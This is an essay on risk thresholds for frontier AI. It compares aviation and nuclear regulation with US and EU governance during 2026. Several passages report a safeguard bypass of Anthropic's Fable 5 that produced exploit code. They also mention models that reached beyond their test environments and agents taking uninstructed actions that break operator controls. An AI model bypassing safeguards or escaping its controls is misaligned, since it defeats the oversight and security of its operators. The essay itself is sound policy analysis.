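Aircraft cross borders, so governments need a way to trust each other's approvals. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, each party must recognise the airworthiness certificates of aircraft registered in other party states if the requirements behind them meet the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets that minimum. Under Article 38, a government that can't or won't meet an ICAO standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other parties. A state can therefore depart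 from a standard without leaving the treaty, as long as it does so openly. The Seoul commitments have no similar rule, so a company whose threshold departs from an international agreement doesn't have to tell anyone.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited its member states. The auditors check whether a government has the laws, staff and procedures to oversee its own industry, but they don't inspect aircraft designs. ICAO publishes the results and flags serious concerns to other states. These audits can reveal that a country has no qualified inspectors, but are much less likely to reveal that a well-staffed regulator trusts its main manufacturer too much.

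### The Boeing 737 MAX

By 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees because it couldn't afford enough engineers to check everything itself. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit applies only to faults classified as catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment put an unwanted activation of MCAS in less serious categories because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. That classification kept the limit from applying to MCAS, since the rules allow less serious faults to happen more often and to result from a single failed part. An AI company could likewise keep a government's risk threshold from applying if the company alone decided which capabilities counted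 as dangerous.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing changed nothing. This was far more risk than the FAA would have accepted in a new design, but the agency, which had warned pilots about the fault, let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The case shows that a numerical risk estimate is not enough to ensure that a home regulator will ground an unsafe aircraft.

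Host governments grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. China ordered its airlines to stop flying it on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed the next day. That evening the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did. These governments could act without American permission because each controls its own airspace and the aircraft on its own register.

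After the 737 MAX crashes, an international panel convened by the FAA found that the agency's staff had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers in 2020. European regulators did their own review and cleared the aircraft to fly two months after the FAA did, and China took longer still. Regulators had recognised each other's certificates because they trusted each other's judgment, but they no longer trusted the FAA's judgment on this aircraft.

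### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI want to bring some of this practice to AI, while accepting that AI risk cannot be estimated as well as engineers estimate the failure of a valve. They propose that a regulator, or failing that a company, should first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then map how a model could cause harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Those capabilities become the company's capability thresholds, and the company tests for them when making day-to-day decisions. The NRC did much the same when it moved from the risk of deaths among people living near a plant to the risk of damage to the reactor core.

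A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm, which is what the public cares about, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. It also lets a company compare dangers. Without a common unit, a company might unknowingly set its threshold for cyberattacks at a level that risks far more deaths than its threshold for biological weapons. Like any limit fixed in advance, a risk threshold also makes an unwelcome result harder to excuse afterwards. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely that is. This can make their thresholds too strict, because other things may prevent the harm, such as attackers having no access to the model.

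Their main concern is that the risks are hard to estimate, because accident data is scarce, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and rare disasters are hard to forecast in any field. So they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests, rather than stop automatically. The NRC took a similar position, even though it had much better data.

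Existing risk limits don't give governments an obvious number to copy for AI. Many regulators use 1 in a million a year for the death of an individual, possibly because they borrowed it from each other. A survey by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, found that acceptable levels for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Those regulators differ by a factor of 100,000 after decades of practice, which suggests that home governments would not choose the same AI threshold if each set its own.

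### An invented example

All the figures here are invented. Suppose a government rules that no model may add more than 0.001 mass-casualty attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. Its intelligence services believe that 20 groups try to carry out such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A company's tests suggest that its new model would raise that chance to 1 in 2,000. The model would add

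$$20 \times \left(\frac{1}{2{,}000} - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right) = 0.008$$

attacks a year, eight times the cap. The company then adds safeguards that block 90% of the help the model gives. The added risk falls to 0.0008, and the model meets the cap.

The same figures yield a capability threshold. Under the cap, a model without safeguards can raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 20, or 0.00005, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. A model therefore needs safeguards once it makes a group more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The company can test for an improvement of that size in trials where volunteers attempt harmless tasks, without re-estimating the number of terrorist groups for each new model.

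If there are 30 groups instead of 20, the same model with the same safeguards adds a risk of 0.0012, which exceeds the cap. The result changes at 25 groups, and it is doubtful that any intelligence service could confidently tell 20 from 30. Even with 20 groups, the model would exceed the cap if the safeguards blocked 85% of the help instead of 90%. Someone who wanted to release the model could therefore choose the estimates that keep it under the cap without lying.

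The cap also doesn't limit the combined risk from several companies' models. Suppose ten companies release similar models with equally good safeguards, and a group that fails with one model tries the next. If each model's safeguards fail independently 10% of the time, the chance that the group gets help from at least one model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Together, the ten models then add about 0.005 attacks a year, five times the cap, even though each company has complied. Aviation regulators handled a similar problem by dividing the total allowable risk among 100 faults. For AI, no company could do this alone, so somebody with authority over all the developers would have to.

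### Should a government choose the number?

Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide for everybody else how many expected deaths a new medicine or a cheaper service is worth, or how much weight future generations deserve, because these aren't technical questions. A home government, unlike a company, answers to voters.

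A home government answers only to its own voters. Nearly everyone living within a mile of an American reactor can vote in American elections or petition to change the rules, but an attack that used an American AI model could happen anywhere. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI risk threshold may have to count harm worldwide. A home government that set such a threshold would have more legitimacy than a company, but foreigners would still have no say in how much risk they bear.

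The economic argument also rests on harm to third parties. An AI developer collects the revenue from a release while strangers bear most of the risk, so it is likely to accept more risk than they would. Nuclear utilities have a financial reason to be stricter, because a melted core ruins the company that owns it. American utilities proposed, as an "investment protection goal", that a new reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 years. This was ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark, and the NRC praised it but declined to make it a requirement. A model, by contrast, still works after somebody uses it to make a weapon, so the developer's losses depend on lawsuits and reputation.

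If a government sets the threshold, a developer still has an incentive to reach a convenient answer, but it will do so through the risk estimate, as the example with 20 and 30 groups shows. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves, or that companies ask outsiders to each judge one step, such as acquiring or releasing a pathogen, so that no assessor controls the final figure. This would help, but it requires a regulator with capable staff.

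The usual objection to government thresholds is that officials know less about frontier AI than the developers do. Even after some seventy years of nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found a shortage of expertise among British regulators and operators. The objection is strong against having officials run all the tests, but weaker against having them set the cap. Companies also know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who is trying to build weapons. In the example, the company could estimate the change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, but only the government could supply the figure of 20.

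The objection that governments are too slow is harder to answer. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its goals, and in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers accepted that British nuclear regulation had become overly cautious and too slow. Anthropic, by contrast, went through five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But a limit on deaths doesn't go out of date when a better model appears, and the NRC hasn't changed its 1986 statement. The translation of the limit into capabilities does go out of date, and a government could let companies revise it as often as they like, provided it checked the results. Those checks could still be slow, and the Taskforce complained mostly about delay.

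A regulator can also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it oversees. The 737 MAX is the obvious warning, and pressure can come from ministers who want an industry to grow. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) examines how far Britain's nuclear reforms might reduce regulatory independence. The risk of capture is a poor reason to let AI developers set their own thresholds, since they are no more independent, but it is a better reason not to rely on the home government alone. Other governments had their own engineers and the legal power to ground the 737 MAX, and several did so before the FAA.

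## The United States: a classified threshold and a voluntary accord

The United States is home to eleven of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, so its government has more opportunities than any other to influence a threshold. Until 2026 it mostly tested models and let the companies set thresholds. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a threshold based on secret tests. That same month his administration held back two leading models without saying publicly what threshold either had crossed.

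### Tests without thresholds

The government's civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar tests, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported. CAISI measured what the models could do, and each company decided how to interpret the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

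The James Madison Institute argued that voluntary testing was enough. If companies shared their models a few weeks before release, it said, officials would have time to find threats and coordinate a response, whereas any new legal power to hold models back would eventually become a political tool. Events in June gave this argument some support, although the administration used a power it already had.

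### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of computer systems against hackers who use AI, and section 3 deals with frontier models. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. They also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
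2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
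4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

A company can decline to join the programme, but it cannot decline the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post making this point by Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn that its model had the label. The order provides no appeal process, and its closing provisions rule out any right that a company could enforce in court.

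An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, welcomed the change to 30 days because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Release schedules therefore partly determined the length of the review, and the Congressional Research Service warned that 30 days might be too short to identify the risks.

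The order's threshold is a capability threshold, but not an intolerable-risk threshold in the sense of the Seoul commitments. It determines which models the government would like to examine, and section 3 does not specify what follows from the examination. If the NSA found that a covered model could break into most American hospital networks, the developer could still release it on day 31 under section 3. The threshold also covers only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but was poor at hacking, would not reach it, although most of the companies' own frameworks would treat that model as a serious problem.

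Section 3 ends by saying that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme through the order anyway, since it invokes no statute that would allow one and courts would quickly block such a scheme. But the restriction applies only to section 3 and doesn't limit what officials may do under other laws, one of which they used ten days later.

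### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

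Researchers at Amazon then found a way round those safeguards. With the right prompts, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The government issued it under export-control law, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

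Anthropic complied but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It also argued that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass attempt. Applying that standard to everyone, it wrote, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

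Anthropic supported its objection with tests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. These are Anthropic's own tests of its own product, and its first statement had mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. But CAISI also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

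The government lifted its export controls in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

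In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Lutnick tied the decision to promises by Anthropic, among them to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches for forbidden requests, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The cost was that Fable 5 now refused more harmless coding requests. The company published four commitments to the government:

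- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- quick notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry

None of these terms specifies a level of risk, so although Anthropic learned what it took to get its models back, it did not learn what would make the government act next time. In the same post, it observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, and proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The companies were therefore offering input on the government's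 threshold, the reverse of the Seoul commitments, in which they were supposed to seek a government's input on their own.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

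OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a limited preview to around 20 companies. It is not entirely clear who chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, whereas OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration believed that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments obtained the model. It was unclear what made a customer eligible.

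OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 did not reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. But it also wrote that government control over access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others.

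*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared the model after further technical tests and talks, and that OpenAI scheduled the general release for Thursday 9 July. The restriction had lasted about two weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, in contrast to the order Anthropic received. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government force its main rival's best model offline.

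### Which threshold did the government apply?

Officials have published no threshold for either decision, so one can only test possible thresholds against what they did.

They may have treated any working bypass as intolerable. This would explain the order against Fable 5, but not the request to OpenAI, since nobody had reported a bypass of GPT-5.6. That standard would also have applied to every other model on the market.

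A threshold based on how much capability a model adds to the tools attackers already have fits even less well, because the bypass of Fable 5 added almost nothing if Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit.

The most charitable reading is that the government considered both how well the underlying model could hack and how far it trusted the safeguards around it. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of filters. Even a bypass that yields only a trivial result is evidence that the filters have gaps, and an official might reasonably have wanted to know how large those gaps were before millions of people started looking for them. This reading would also explain the caution about GPT-5.6. The approach is sensible, but no one in the government has said publicly that it was the one they took.

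Neither company could have looked up the threshold beforehand, because the NSA's tests were not due until 1 August. OpenAI had a month of meetings in which to find out what worried officials. Anthropic had also worked with government testers, but its model became unavailable three days after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. It added that the administration's poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt the company. A published threshold would also have helped the government answer that doubt by pointing to the rule.

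The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argued that export-control law does not easily cover access to a chatbot. The model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, so a foreign user has only potential access to any controlled information in them. The Commerce Department's export bureau has taken the view that potential access is not a release. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the list entry that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

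Critics with quite different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached that view on 26 June, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* did so in August. The description is reasonable, although an ordinary licensing system would have told applicants what they had to show. A home government can act too slowly, as US regulators did in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, or too quickly, as officials may have done in June 2026 when they withdrew an AI model over a bypass whose seriousness its maker disputed. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot easily judge whether it has done either.

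### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use in testing, or when companies would start to use the framework. The next day, officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it.

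What the public knows comes mostly from people who were briefed or spoke to those who were. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gathered these details:

- The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
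- Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

The limit on employees is stricter than anything in the order's text. It could be useful because a company can do harm with a model it has not released, and most oversight proposals start only at release.

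Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend on risk grounds, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. Some of the open-weight models that most worry U.S. officials also come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them anyway. American developers of open models are unsure whether the exclusion helps them. They face no review, but customers may come to prefer models that have passed one.

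In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* reported that month that the White House had still not released the document. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed questions that no outsider could answer, including whether a company in the programme may still share its models with foreign governments. If it may not, host governments would lose the kind of access that let Britain's institute test Fable 5 before its launch.

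Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to do what they promised in Seoul. A developer could align its own cyber threshold with its home government's only if officials had briefed it, and even then it probably couldn't explain the choice in its published framework.

### Could the government publish the trigger and keep the tests secret?

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release and that some of its methods should stay classified. De Mooy proposes export controls as a model for reform. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and chip performance levels at which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish the kinds of capability that make a model "covered",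 the standard of evidence, and the steps the NSA director follows to reach a decision. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

De Mooy, like the Frontier Model Forum, would use published computing-power thresholds, such as those in California's law and some federal bills, only as a first filter.

De Mooy's other proposals concern what happens once a review is triggered. The review would have a fixed maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose from a closed list of outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction, and give written reasons that the developer could appeal. They would also publish their criteria for choosing which organisations get early access (about 100 had it by August) and yearly figures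 on how many models they had reviewed and with what results. These rules would bring the review trigger closer to an intolerable-risk threshold, because a government that restricted a model would have to say in writing what it found unacceptable.

There are security and technical reasons to keep the tests secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is otherwise critical of the order but grants that classified tests prevent adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the Commerce Department's centre, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn from widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that no model has seen.

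Both reasons apply more to the questions than to the criterion. The government could announce that it would cover any model able to turn a newly discovered flaw in a major browser into a complete attack without human help, while keeping secret which browsers and flaws it used, how many attempts it allowed, and how often the model had to succeed. A developer could run its own version of the test and make a good guess at the result. Foreign intelligence services would learn little, because OpenAI already discusses its own threshold in similar terms. Publication would let a developer aim to finish just below the criterion, but a company that officials have briefed in private can already do that.

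### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that three of them had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

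Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes nearly the whole text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking other systems | How much danger is too much |
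| Internal team | To check that the controls work and to fix problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Who is qualified, and by what method they test |
| Committee of the board | To oversee the others, receive their reports and make sure that problems get fixed | What the committee must do if nobody can fix a problem |

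The Accord contains no thresholds, which limits what the audits can achieve. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company decided to act only once a model could shut down a national power grid by itself. Its monitoring might work perfectly and pass the audit even while the model helped criminals break into one hospital after another. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so two companies' audits may not even be comparable.

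All six companies had already promised more in Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, to stop. The other five American companies that made the Seoul commitments, including Amazon and Microsoft, have not signed the Accord. Neither the Accord nor section 3 of the June order mentions any international agreement.

The Accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

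Supporters see the accord as progress. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step that the leader of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that companies can adapt their controls as models change and choose expert auditors without waiting for the government to license any. If something goes wrong, it said, audit reports would help courts distinguish recklessness from honest error. It added that a public promise may be easier to enforce than it looks, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might take action against a company that breaks one.

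This last argument works best for specific promises. A regulator could easily show that a company had hired no auditor, but to show that its controls were not "robust", the regulator would first have to define the word, thereby setting the standard that the Accord omits.

The Cato Institute raised several of these problems. The Accord doesn't specify who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or what happens to a new developer that never signed. Cato worried most that the Accord sets no limits on the government, which could still use export controls to take a model off the market, as it had in June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks, by contrast, treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,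 2026).

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes the Accord as a turn away from the scrutiny Trump ordered in June. The Accord is broader than the June order in that it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, but the government has no part in any of the four layers.

### Federal action since October

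On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break their operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists five phases, from preparation to reporting. The practices include concrete computer security measures, such as limiting agents to a short list of approved network addresses and checking that the shutdown mechanism works before restarting them. They are much less specific about risk, and the government leaves the threshold to the company. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*,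 a developer should start or resume training only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

The Commerce Department's testing centre has become weaker and less open. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had ceased. The centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent head. It dismissed a director within days of hiring them in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. These details come from an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which also quotes former officials as saying that a White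 House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will shape the findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring more money.

The centre still measures models. Its new chemistry test with Scale AI has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly, but nobody has said what score would be too high. The models also tended to answer even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous, FedScoop reported.

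Congress may still take a larger role. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. In August, Trahan had objected to leaving that oversight inside the national security apparatus.

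The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. A company could include an intolerable-risk threshold in those standards, but the White House did not mention one in its statement.

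## The European Union and California: laws that leave developers to set the threshold

The European Union and California require frontier developers to set thresholds for harms named in the law, but let the developers decide where to set them. A public authority can review that decision, although the EU's authority can do much more about a bad one than California's. These laws require more of companies than the White House Accord does, but they still leave companies to make a decision that regulators make in the nuclear industry.

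### How the EU selects models

Regulators presume that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the AI Act. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm that only the most capable models make possible. The Act imposes duties on the developers of these models but does not ban them. A company could train a model with a hundred times that much computation and sell it lawfully in Europe, provided that it assessed and mitigated the risks.

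The Act gives no figure for how much risk is too much. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice that fills in some of the detail. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting.

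Those experts wrote the chapter with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, so the threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models. They suggested that the Commission raise it, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider capabilities as well. A regulator with hundreds of safety frameworks to read would probably read few of them closely.

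### What a company promises under the Code

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The drafters chose these risks partly by taking "international approaches" into account, as the AI Act requires. This link to international agreements is looser than the one in the Seoul commitments, since an approach need not be a binding agreement.

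For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable *risk tiers*, which are levels of danger described in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company may also include estimates of likelihood. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method ensures that it is. It must also apply a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model, safeguards that fail, and capabilities that improve after the assessment.

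Suppose a company measures how much its models raise novices' success rate in a harmless laboratory task. It starts the top tier at 20 percentage points and accepts models in that tier only with strict safeguards. A new model scores 17. If the company's test results have tended to be about 5 points too low, the margin raises the score to 22, and the company must treat the model as top-tier. But the company could have started that tier at 40 points if it had an argument the regulator would accept.

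Under the rule about an unreached tier, a company whose model passes its highest tier must define a higher one, so no tier is the final limit. The decision on whether the risk is acceptable serves as the intolerable-risk threshold, and the tiers are only an input to that decision.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must:

1. hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary
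2. add safety or security mitigations
3. identify, analyse and judge the risks again before it proceeds

This applies to developing a model and using it internally, as well as selling it. The Seoul promise to stop covered only the extreme case.

The regulator is the Commission's AI Office. It receives the complete framework within five business days of the company's final approval, which can come as late as two weeks before the model goes on sale. The office might therefore have about a week to read a company's first framework. It also receives a report on each model before release, which explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for a response before releasing the model.

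Many of the Code's requirements depend on whether a measure is "appropriate", which the glossary defines partly by best practice and the state of the art. Best practice means what developers of such models accept as best. This gives a cautious company some influence over its rivals, because the AI Office can ask them about a good method in that company's framework. If the whole industry became laxer, the standard for an appropriate measure would weaken too.

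The Code requires a company's framework to describe whether outside actors, "including governments", influence the decision to proceed with a model and, if so, by what process. The report on each model must then state whether they did. A company can truthfully answer that no government had any influence, but it must give that answer to a regulator. The public may see less, because signatories publish summaries only when necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

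### A host government with legal powers

Mistral AI, in France, is the only one of the twenty Seoul companies headquartered in the EU. The EU is a host jurisdiction for nearly every other frontier developer. The Code's drafters gave three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as examples of the most advanced on the EU market.

The Seoul commitments gave host governments no role in setting thresholds, but the EU gave itself one by controlling who may sell in its market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

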